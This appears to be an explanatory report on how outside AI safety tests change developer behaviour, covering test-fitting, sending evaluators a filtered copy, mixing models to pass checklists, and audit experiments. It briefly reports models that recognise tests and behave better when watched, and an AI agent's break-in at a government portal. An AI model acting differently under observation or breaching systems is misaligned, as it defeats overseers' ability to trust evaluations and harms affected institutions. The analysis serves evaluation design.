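# How external AI safety evaluations change developer behaviour: gaming, displacement and test design

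## What external evaluation of AI is, and how it could change a developer's behaviour

An external evaluation of AI is a test or review of an AI system, or of the company behind it, that is done by an outside body or by the company to satisfy an outside body. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release, and the evaluator is the body that runs the test. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying, or try to get past the safeguards (refusals, filters, limits on who may use the model) meant to keep users from getting dangerous help. Others examine the developer's procedures rather than the model.

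Governments, auditors and corporate buyers rely on these tests because otherwise they would have to take the developer's word. But a developer usually knows that a test is coming, and often roughly what it will contain, so it has time to prepare. That preparation may make the model safer, may only raise its score, or may take up the time of staff who would otherwise have looked for problems of their own choosing.

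### Who tests, and for whom

The best-known government evaluator is the UK's AI Security Institute, which began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests of whether a model helps people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether it can act for long stretches without human oversight, and how well its safeguards hold. The methods range from automated question sets to red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. One common format is the "capture the flag" exercise, where the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. A light round takes a few days, and the deepest takes several weeks.

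At that early stage, the Institute thought the science was too young to certify any system as safe, but it claimed that independent tests push developers to try harder. For example, a developer might strengthen its safeguards after evaluators report a specific attack that works. This is plausible, but the Institute had a stake in the answer and gave no measure of how often developers respond that way or how broadly their fixes work.

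The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that it tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers, focusing on national security risks. In November 2026 the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

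Private evaluators are mostly nonprofits, and there are only a few dozen organisations in the field worldwide. They include METR, which measures how well models work on their own, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. Some evaluators work under contract; METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access to unreleased models. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes three jobs for outside evaluators in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They may check how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, test the same safety claims by their own methods, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. A developer needs good records to prepare for the first job, and has to guess which methods the evaluator will use to prepare for the second.

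The terms of access favour the developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in late September 2026, draws on SecureBio's disclosure about its work on OpenAI's model Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four. A voluntary standard among evaluators says 20 or more are often necessary. Money and friendship between evaluators and developers also complicate evaluations. Anthropic's first "embedded" evaluator, with access like an employee's, is the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to companies.

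Unlike other evaluators, auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. An audit may or may not include tests of the model. Financial audit is the obvious precedent, but nobody has yet settled what the standard should contain for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

Buyers seldom test a model's safety themselves. They look at public rankings or ask for a certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate covers the organisation's management system and does not score individual models. Rankings have no legal force, but a developer that expects to lose sales if it falls in a ranking has as much reason to prepare for that ranking as for a government test.

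### Which checks are voluntary and which are law

As of December 2026, most outside testing of frontier models is voluntary for the developer. The European Union comes closest to requiring it. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to evaluate those models, attack them in testing and document the results. The EU's AI Office can also run evaluations itself or appoint experts to do so. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) lists the powers behind this: access to source code and model weights, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Separate duties cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, on a later timetable.

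The Act still lets a developer do its required testing in-house, but signatories to the Code of Practice commit to using independent evaluators for these models, with exceptions. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance.

Federal arrangements in the United States are voluntary by design. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a framework under which developers may give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

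On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document carries no penalties, names no supervising agency and leaves open what an auditor must test. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

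State law is less settled. New York's RAISE Act, which centres on published safety protocols and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In their 2025 versions, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. NPR reported in September that no law anywhere mandated third-party evaluation. Illinois SB 315, which concerns outside audits of frontier developers, may be an exception, but its current text and start date need to be checked. China already requires certain AI services to pass a security assessment before public launch.

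Australia plans to legislate for mandatory incident reporting and independent evaluation of frontier models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). It was a response to a break-in by an OpenAI agent at a government health statistics portal in June, which the government did not hear about until September. The national AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and a new regulator would penalise companies that refuse them, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. There is no draft bill yet, and the law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement gives neither a start date nor a threshold for which companies fall in scope.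 The duties would form part of the Australian AI Standards. Information Age reported in July that the government expected to bring legislation on those standards to parliament in early 2027.

### Four responses to one test

Tarn, an invented developer, is three months from releasing a model. A government institute tells Tarn that it will send the model 200 requests for help with cyberattacks and publish the share it fulfils. Tarn's staff test the current version on a similar set and find that it helps with 30%. They have four options.

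They can reduce the risk. Tarn trains the model to recognise requests for help with many kinds of attack, in many languages and however the user words them. It also checks that network defenders can still get help with legitimate work.

They can fit the model to the test. The institute has published examples from earlier rounds, so Tarn trains the model on similar requests, and it learns to refuse that style of request and little else.

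A developer can change which version of its model the institute tests. Tarn, for example, sends the institute a copy with an extra filter in front of it, but sells business customers the model without the filter.

They can also change nothing in response to the test and may still avoid a bad score. For example, Tarn's safety staff might have scheduled the broad retraining before anyone mentioned a test, and then carried it out as planned.

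The table shows invented figures for all four through to release. Each percentage is the share of attack requests the model fulfils, so lower is safer.

| Tarn's response | Published score | Released model, on attack requests outside the test | Same measure, had there been no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Fit the model to the test | 5% | 28% | 30% |
| Change the version tested | 5% | 30% | 30% |
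| Do nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The institute's report contains only the first column of figures, so a reader could not tell the four Tarns apart. A more suspicious evaluator could discover the second column by writing new requests and buying access as an ordinary customer. That would expose the fitted model and the switched version. The evaluator still could not tell which Tarn improved its model because of the test and which ignored the test, since their models behave identically.

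In practice, the tested and released versions of a model can differ without any attempt to deceive, because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that it is often difficult to give an outsider a near-identical version with full records of the original tests. A model can change after release too, and the AI Security Institute says that additions such as web search, other new tools and further training for a specific field may call for a new test. A single developer can also combine these responses, with one team improving the safeguards while another tunes the model to the institute's published examples.

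### Gaming, coverage and displacement

Gaming means improving the measured result without a matching gain in the safety the test is meant to measure. The second and third Tarns are both gaming. A model looks safer if it refuses often on a test of safeguards or if it fails a test of dangerous capability, so gaming a capability test means getting the model to underperform.

Gaming can happen without anyone intending it. Test questions circulate on the internet, and a developer may collect them by accident along with other training text from the web, which researchers call contamination. Engineers choosing among twenty candidate versions of a model may pick the one that scores best on an in-house copy of an external test, and that score partly reflects luck on those particular questions. Evaluators face the same problem when they look for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability.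 The AI Security Institute practises on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same set for both would inflate the result.

A newer source of misleading scores is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, visible in its output or internal activity, that it is probably being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will score too well even if its developer did nothing to cause this. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research was more reassuring on a related point, telling NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

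Intent matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. A penalty may deter a developer from sending evaluators a doctored version of its model, but it does little about contamination that nobody noticed. Outsiders can rarely establish intent from scores, and deliberate and accidental gaming do the same damage when a government is deciding whether to trust a result.

Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law originated in monetary policy, where the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that reliable statistical patterns broke down once the authorities tried to use them to set policy. Tarn's refusal rate on 200 requests may have been a fair guide to the model's general behaviour as long as nobody at Tarn was trying to change that rate specifically.

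The scope for this depends partly on coverage, which is the share of important risks that a test examines. If five kinds of cyberattack matter equally and the institute's requests deal with two, its coverage is 40%, and Tarn can earn a perfect score without addressing the other three. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another, so a weak result in one area is little guide to the rest. Low coverage can do harm even without gaming, because a sincere developer may focus its effort on the risks that the test examines.

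Displacement is the movement of staff time or attention from a developer's own inquiry into risks to what an outside test requires. Suppose Tarn's six cyber risk staff had set aside a month to find out whether the model can chain small intrusions into a large one. With the test coming, they instead spend the month preparing documents, setting up access for the institute and rehearsing the 200 requests. Even if Tarn does nothing to game the score, it may end up knowing less about its model than it would have without the test. An outside test can also add to what a developer learns, if the evaluator brings skills that the developer's staff lack. This is the third job the Frontier Model Forum gives outsiders, and the Forum says that outside assessments complement internal work and do not replace it. But the Forum is an association of developers describing how the arrangement ought to work, and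 evidence is needed to show whether a given test adds to internal inquiry or displaces it.

### What the developer would have done anyway

The first and fourth Tarns release identical models, but the test improved only one of them. The effect of a test on a developer is the difference between what happened with the test and what would have happened without it. By this measure, the test cut the rate at which models fulfilled attack requests by 25 percentage points for the Tarn that reduced the risk, by 2 for the Tarn that fitted its model to the test, and by nothing for the other two. The last column of the table can be known only in an invented example, because a real developer either faced the test or did not. This is the counterfactual problem, and it applies to every claim that an evaluation made AI safer or less safe.

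Researchers have to find a substitute for the missing column, and the easy substitutes are misleading. If they compare a developer's models before and after a test, they attribute to the test everything else that changed in the meantime, in an industry that replaces its models every few months. The comparison can also understate the test's effect. If Tarn starts work on the day it hears of the test, a comparison that begins on the day of the test misses the improvement Tarn has already made.

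Comparing developers that undergo tests with those that don't can mislead when testing is voluntary. The companies that volunteer may be the careful ones, which would have had better safeguards anyway. Companies can also decline an evaluator or limit its time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms. Mandatory testing would remove some of this self-selection, but if it applied to every frontier developer from the same day, there would be no untested group for comparison.

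The cleanest way to measure how a test affects behaviour is to choose at random who faces it, or who faces which kind, so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. There are too few frontier developers for this to work well, and most of the randomised evidence comes from other industries.

Displacement is the hardest effect to identify in this way. A repaired safeguard leaves a trace in the model, and a score fitted to the test may fall when someone writes new questions. Tarn's six people never carried out their month of investigation, so there is no result to inspect, and unless somebody kept the original plan, an outsider cannot tell that the work was ever planned.

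## Theory of how a developer behaves when it knows the test

Nobody can observe the same developer both with and without a test at the same time, but a mathematical model can cover both cases. The modeller makes assumptions about what the developer wants and what it gives up by making an effort, then works out how it would respond to each kind of test. The results depend heavily on those assumptions, and economists designed several of the models below to describe teachers, builders or speeding drivers.

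### Effort moves to the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several duties whose employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to give up teaching creative thinking and writing and drill the basic skills on the exam instead. In the model, the worker divides their attention among all the duties, so an hour spent on one makes the next hour on any other harder. Rewarding a measured duty therefore draws time away from the others.

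Suppose a developer has 10 staff-weeks to divide between two risks, A and B. Its safety on each risk is the square root of the weeks it spends there, so each extra week adds less than the one before. Society values safety on both risks equally, so the average of the two safety levels is a fair measure of the outcome. The developer cares only about its score on whichever risk the evaluator tests.

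| What the developer expects the test to cover | Weeks on A | Weeks on B | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 10 | 0 | 1.58 |
| A or B with equal chance | 5 | 5 | 2.24 |
| A with 80% chance, B with 20% | 9.4 | 0.6 | 1.92 |

The last row comes from maximising 0.8√a + 0.2√b, where a and b are the weeks spent on each risk and add up to 10. At the best split, a little more time on A adds as much as a little more on B, which happens when a is 16 times b. So a developer that thinks A is four times as likely as B spends 16 times as long on it. Even so, the roughly half a week it spends on B recovers about half of the safety lost when the evaluator announces A.

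Whether announcing a test of A does harm depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have spent all 10 weeks on safety anyway, split evenly between the two risks, the test cuts average safety from 2.24 to 1.58, and the whole loss is due to displacement. If it would have spent only two weeks, one on each risk, the test raises average safety from 1 to 1.58. The test makes no difference to average safety if the developer would have spent five weeks, split evenly.

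Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that rewarding measured work can be worse than offering no such reward. In their example, a builder is renovating a home, and the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how much care goes into the job. A careless job is worth nothing, even if it is finished on time. The builder doesn't mind working up to a point, so will put in some hours for a flat fee and divide them as the owner asks. Under these conditions the flat fee is the best contract, because any bonus for finishing on time moves all of the builder's attention away from care.

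That conclusion holds only if the two kinds of work compete for the same hours. In a more general version of the model, where the employer cannot measure the second task at all, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The best reward shrinks, possibly below zero, when the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive), and grows when work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

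Preparing for one AI safety test probably helps with some other safety work and takes time away from the rest. Training a model to refuse many forms of cyberattack request may also help it refuse some biological ones. But staff who spend a month on paperwork for one test cannot spend that month on anything else. A developer racing to release also has commercial reasons to cut safety hours or spend them where customers will notice, so goodwill alone may not lead it to divide those hours as an evaluator would like. The evaluator cannot eliminate the reward for a good score if buyers and investors respond to the score anyway.

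Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer who can split duties between workers should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could likewise assign some staff to work with outside evaluators and others to look for unknown risks, provided that it does not take people from the second group whenever a test approaches.

### Why a fixed, published test cannot reward work outside it

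In the two-risk example, the evaluator could choose to test B, but in practice the developer may know of risks that the evaluator has never considered. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this situation as a game between one evaluator and one developer.

Here θ is an AI model that the developer could build, F is the set of all tasks that matter, and |F| is the number of tasks in F. The model's score on task f is f(θ). Each task's social weight, μ(f), is its importance in the real world, and the weights add up to one. The evaluator wants the weighted average score across F to be as high as possible, but can run only the tasks in a smaller set, F_E.

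The evaluator first publishes its scoring rule and its method for choosing tasks from F_E. The developer then chooses θ. Finally, the evaluator picks the tasks and posts the score, which is the developer's entire payoff.

If the method always picks the same tasks, the developer knows them when it chooses θ, and nothing outside them can affect its score. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed test can guarantee the best outcome for society when F_E leaves out part of F. The proof takes a model that the fixed test does not rank first and adds an untested task on which that model does so well that society would have preferred it. This is a worst-case result, so a fixed test could still work well if its tasks happened to reward the same improvements as the untested ones.

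The proposed alternative is to draw one task at random from F_E after the developer has committed to a model. The developer does not know what F_E contains, so it relies on a belief π̃, where π̃(f) is the probability it assigns to task f being drawn. Its best response is the model with the highest average score under that belief. The developer can therefore put effort into a task the evaluator has never heard of, as long as it thinks the task might be drawn.

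Call society's loss the gap between the best weighted average score that any model could reach and the one that the developer's model does reach. Truong and colleagues show that

loss ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π̃).

B is the most that changing the model can alter the score on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum over all tasks of the absolute difference between μ(f) and π̃(f). It is 0 when the developer's belief matches the social weights and 1 when the two have no task in common.

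In the two-risk example, B is √10, or about 3.16, and μ gives each risk a half. The belief that puts 80% on risk A and 20% on risk B is at a distance of 0.3 from μ, so the bound is 3.79, while the actual loss is 0.32. A loss is an average of differences that are each at most B, so it cannot exceed B, and the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. The bound supports the direction of the argument better than it predicts the size of any loss.

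The argument depends on what the developer believes the evaluator can test, and the evaluator benefits if the developer overestimates this. Relying on such overestimation is doubtful in frontier AI, because the developer deals with only a handful of evaluators, supplies their access and can read the methods that some of them publish. If a developer correctly guesses that nobody can test B, it will ignore B even if the evaluator chooses what to test at random.

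The game also leaves out other reasons a developer might have to work on B, such as avoiding a public accident, so it overstates how much the developer would neglect B. It understates the risk of gaming, because a higher f(θ) in the model is always a real improvement on that task, and the developer has no way to fake one.

### What repeated tests reveal

A score from a single task is too noisy for a public ranking. If the evaluator draws k tasks instead, the variance of the score falls to roughly σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across tasks. But the developer sees which tasks came up, and after t rounds it has seen m = kt of them. Truong and colleagues bound the loss at that point by

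4Bm/(m + |F|).

The developer starts with a belief equal to μ and updates it as tasks appear. Its new belief is a weighted average of the frequencies it has observed, with weight m/(m + |F|), and its original belief, with the remaining weight. The distance between the new belief and μ is therefore at most m/(m + |F|), and substituting this value into the earlier bound gives the result.

With 400 tasks, the loss is at most 0.36B after the evaluator has revealed 40 and at most 0.8B after 100. At 134, the bound given by the formula exceeds B, which is already the maximum possible loss. In general, the bound is informative only while m, the number of revealed tasks, is below a third of |F|, the total number.

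Even that result assumes a developer that is slow to update its beliefs. The proof, though not the wording of the theorem, gives the developer's starting belief as much weight as |F| observed tasks. If the starting belief had the weight of only one task, the bound would be 4Bm/(m + 1), which exceeds B as soon as the evaluator reveals a single task. A company that has been through several rounds with the same institute probably updates much faster than the proof assumes. However, the formula is only an upper bound on the loss. If the evaluator's tasks are a fair sample of what matters, a developer that learns them all has learned what society wants it to work on.

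The paper's remedy is for the evaluator to keep repairing its coverage, for example by using incident reports from users. If it replaces a share ρ (rho) of its task mix each round, its original bias is multiplied by 1 − ρ each round. At ρ = 0.1, about 35% of that bias remains after ten rounds. Some error persists because each repair is imperfect.

Truong and colleagues simulated this with skills inferred from 48 AI systems' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multi-subject question set. The simulated evaluator could see four of the eight skills. Without repairs, the loss grew from round to round, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With repairs, it rose to a peak and then fell. The simulated developer was an equation that followed the theory, so the results check the algebra but are not evidence about companies. Real evaluators may also be too slow for the remedy to work.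 HELM, a public collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, by the paper's count.

### When to announce a test and when to keep it secret

In the two-risk example, keeping the test secret leads the developer to divide its effort between the risks because it always spends its 10 weeks working on them. A developer that is free to do no work on either risk may respond to a secret test by ignoring it.

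Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers to explain how people respond when they know what will be checked. A few police officers hidden on a large road network do not deter speeding, because a driver on any given road will probably not meet them. If the police announce which road they are on, drivers at least slow down there. Similarly, Lazear concludes that for pupils who find learning difficult, the school should announce exactly what the test requires.

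An example with invented figures shows how the same reasoning applies to AI. There are ten risks, the evaluator can test one, and a developer that fails the test loses 20. The developer fixes a risk if the fix costs less than the expected loss from leaving it alone. That loss is 20 for a risk the evaluator has named, 3.3 for each risk on a shortlist of six, and 2 for each of the ten if the evaluator reveals nothing. The table gives the number of risks the developer fixes.

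| Cost of fixing each risk | Evaluator names the risk | Evaluator draws from a shortlist of six | Evaluator reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator does best to keep secret which risk it will test when fixes take few resources, and to name the risk when they take many. In between, it does better to focus the threat of testing on some of the risks without revealing which of those it will test. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related conclusion about policing, that the best strategy for minimising crime can include random periods of unusually heavy surveillance.

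These results depend on the cost of a fix relative to the cost of failure, and they assume that fixes are all-or-nothing. Some safeguards fit that assumption, since half a filter for dangerous requests may be little use. For a frontier developer, the main cost of a fix may be a delayed release, and most current tests are voluntary and carry no penalty. That puts many developers near the bottom of the table, where a secret test achieves nothing. Heavier penalties would strengthen the case for keeping tests secret.

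Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, examine a different advantage that the person facing the test may have. Their worker has two tasks and is the only one who knows which takes less effort. With transparent rewards, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer doesn't reveal which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk divides effort more evenly. They identify settings where an opaque scheme beats every transparent one and eliminates the entire loss caused by the worker's private knowledge. The drawback, according to a longer abstract of the same paper, is that the worker bears more risk for each unit of total effort.

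This result depends on the developer's dislike of risk. In the square-root example, diminishing returns gave the developer a reason to hedge, but with constant returns a developer that cared only about its average score would put all its effort into the likelier risk. AI developers know better than outsiders which safety problems are easy to fix, so that part of the theory fits them. Their attitude to risk is less clear. A company about to sell shares to the public may fear one bad result, while a company that expects to replace its AI model within months may care little about it. Where testing is voluntary, a developer that finds an opaque test too risky can decline to take it.

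### When the score itself can be wrong

A developer that raises its score on risk A may raise the error in the score as well as its actual safety. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) treat a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to the goal when selecting for higher and higher values of the measure.

Whether selecting for a high score on the measure also raises the goal depends on how extreme the discrepancies between the two can be. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the measure. When the goal's variance is twice that of the discrepancy and the two are independent, about two-thirds of any very high score reflects the goal. The correlation between measure and goal still fades to zero among the highest scorers, so the measure no longer ranks them reliably,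 even though they all do well on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. In their strong case, very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal, and they tend to occur where the goal is low. Selecting for the measure then drives the goal to its minimum.

Real safety scores stop at 100%, so the limits in these proofs do not apply literally, but the distinction is still useful. A developer choosing among slightly different training runs is probably near the benign case, because no run has a very large error. But if a developer discovers a trick, such as a filter that recognises the wording of the test, it has found a very large error and can score well without making its model safe.

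Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, assume such tricks exist and ask how an evaluator should respond. The evaluator wants to approve only those who meet a baseline. The party being tested wants approval regardless, and can secretly feed the test a false version of itself at a cost. In the best test, the pass mark is above the baseline, and some who fall short still have a chance of approval, so they have less to gain from cheating.

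Suppose a model needs a true safety score of 60, approval is worth 100 to the developer, and each point of exaggeration costs the developer 5. The developer will then exaggerate by at most 20 points. If the pass mark is 60, models with true scores above 40 can pass. If it is 80, the developer can profitably reach it only with a model whose true score is at least 60. But developers of models with true scores between 60 and 80 have to cheat to get the approval their models deserve, and the evaluator relies on them to do so.

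Now suppose that the scale ends at 75. A developer whose model is at 59 can reach the top at a cost of 80 and come out 20 ahead. If the evaluator approves honest scores of 59 one time in five, honesty is also worth 20, so the developer gains nothing by cheating. An earlier version of Perez-Richet and Skreta's *Test Design under Falsification* warns that the cheating in such a scheme can be very costly for those being tested. The published version says that technologies that detect falsification let the evaluator build an extra cost of cheating into the test by devaluing certain results.

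The scheme works only if cheating carries some expense or risk for the developer and the evaluator knows roughly how much. For AI developers there may be almost none. Tarn spent almost nothing sending the institute a filtered copy of its model. An evaluator that also tests the version on sale increases the risk, because it may catch the difference. The evaluator could also set a stricter pass mark than it needs. The random approvals are harder to imagine, because a government would have to promise in advance to approve some models it knew were below its own standard, and many evaluators report findings without approving anything.

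### A rule for downstream firms can weaken the developer's effort

Many firms build products on an AI model that another company trained. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level only for these downstream firms. In their theoretical model, the developer invests in safety first, the downstream firm then adds more, and the two share the revenue from the final product.

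Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two firms split evenly, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds 1 unit, so final safety is 2 and each firm makes a profit of 3.

Then the regulator requires downstream products to reach a safety level of 1.8, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now stop investing, because the downstream firm must reach 1.8 alone. The downstream firm does so because it still makes a small profit of 0.36. The developer's earnings rise to 3.6, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

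A minimum below 1.5 for final safety would have changed nothing, because the developer would earn more by investing as before. A minimum of 2.2 raises final safety to that level, but the developer still contributes only about 0.1, just enough to keep the downstream firm in business. If the regulator also requires 1.1 from the developer, each firm adds 1.1 and earns 3.19. Both earn more than with no rule, because each can count on the other's investment.

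These figures assume a fixed revenue split, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over it. They find that a weak rule backfires in many cases if, without any rule, the developer would have invested something in safety and the downstream firm would have made a profit. In one of their numerical examples, which has three downstream firms, a rule that applies only to those firms lowers safety in two of the three uses.

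The result depends on safety being a single quantity that the downstream firm can top up when the developer supplies less. That is reasonable for filters on a medical chatbot, but less so for dangerous knowledge inside the AI model, which a downstream firm may be unable to remove. Large developers also sell directly to the public, which gives them a reason to invest in safety whatever their business customers do. The theoretical model also leaves out gaming, because it assumes that everyone subject to a rule complies with it. Its main lesson for outside tests is that a compulsory test of downstream products alone could reduce the developer's own safety work even without gaming. The EU's AI Act avoids the simplest version of this problem because it covers developers as well as downstream uses.

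### Requirements that a developer can pass by mixing models

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which safety requirements a regulator could enforce through money alone if it sees only a model's outputs. In their scheme, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, which ties the amount it may earn to its model's performance on a sample of test data. The regulator wants terms under which every compliant developer expects to make a profit and no non-compliant developer expects to recover the fee.

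Singh and colleagues prove that such terms exist if and only if the non-compliant results form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.

A developer can pass a two-part requirement by choosing at random between two models that each fail it. Suppose a model must answer more than 60% of questions correctly for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. If the developer sends each question to one of the two models with equal probability, the combined system scores 70% on average for both groups and passes.

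The regulator cannot fix this by adjusting the licences. Under any licence, the mixture's expected income is the average of the two models' expected incomes. If neither model can recover the fee, the mixture cannot either, even though it meets the requirement. A single model that scores 70% for both groups produces the same results as the mixture, so terms that keep out both failing models keep out this one too.

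Checklists are prone to this problem because a model that fails any item is non-compliant. The set of models that fail at least one item is usually not convex, even when the set that fails each item is. A requirement on a single average, such as overall accuracy, does not have this problem.

Whether the mixture counts as evasion is debatable, because users in both groups do get 70% of their answers right, and a regulator that cares about the service as a whole might be satisfied. Mixing is harder to defend for security. If each of two models is vulnerable to a different kind of attack, a random mixture exposes users to both, because an attacker can keep trying until the vulnerable model answers.

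The theorem assumes that developers know how their own models would perform, care about expected profit and face payments that vary with test results. Large AI companies respond to money, but current tests of frontier models do not come with licences that make earnings depend on scores. A developer may also misjudge its own model, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Even without the full scheme, the mixing problem could affect any evaluator that tests only through the public interface and applies a checklist, because companies already route different requests to different models for ordinary business reasons.

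## Randomised experiments with auditors and inspections in other industries

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some AI developers to an external evaluation and others to none. Randomised trials of AI instead study the people who use it. In the trials that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers, some participants get an AI tool and others work without it, which measures the tool's effect but not how a test affects the company that made it.

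The closest substitutes for randomised experiments on AI developers are experiments on factories and hospitals. Their managers, like AI developers, know that an outsider will check them, and can respond either by improving or by arranging a good result without improving. There are enough factories and hospitals to assign them randomly to two groups.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly outside audits for factories with a high potential for pollution. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

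Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found signs that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. An auditor caught filing an inaccurate report could in theory lose its certification, but the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

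The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit, most of them in textiles. The researchers randomly placed 233 under new terms for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost of the work with a small margin.
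- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned without notice to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but not where it would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

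Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories audited under the old terms. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and 7% over it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

The next table combines Duflo and colleagues' estimates for all the pollutants they measured.

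| Terms of the audit | Auditors' readings within the limit | Rechecks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new terms therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once, and they reported more pollution where the new terms applied. So the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

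A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that factories under the new terms also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

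The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

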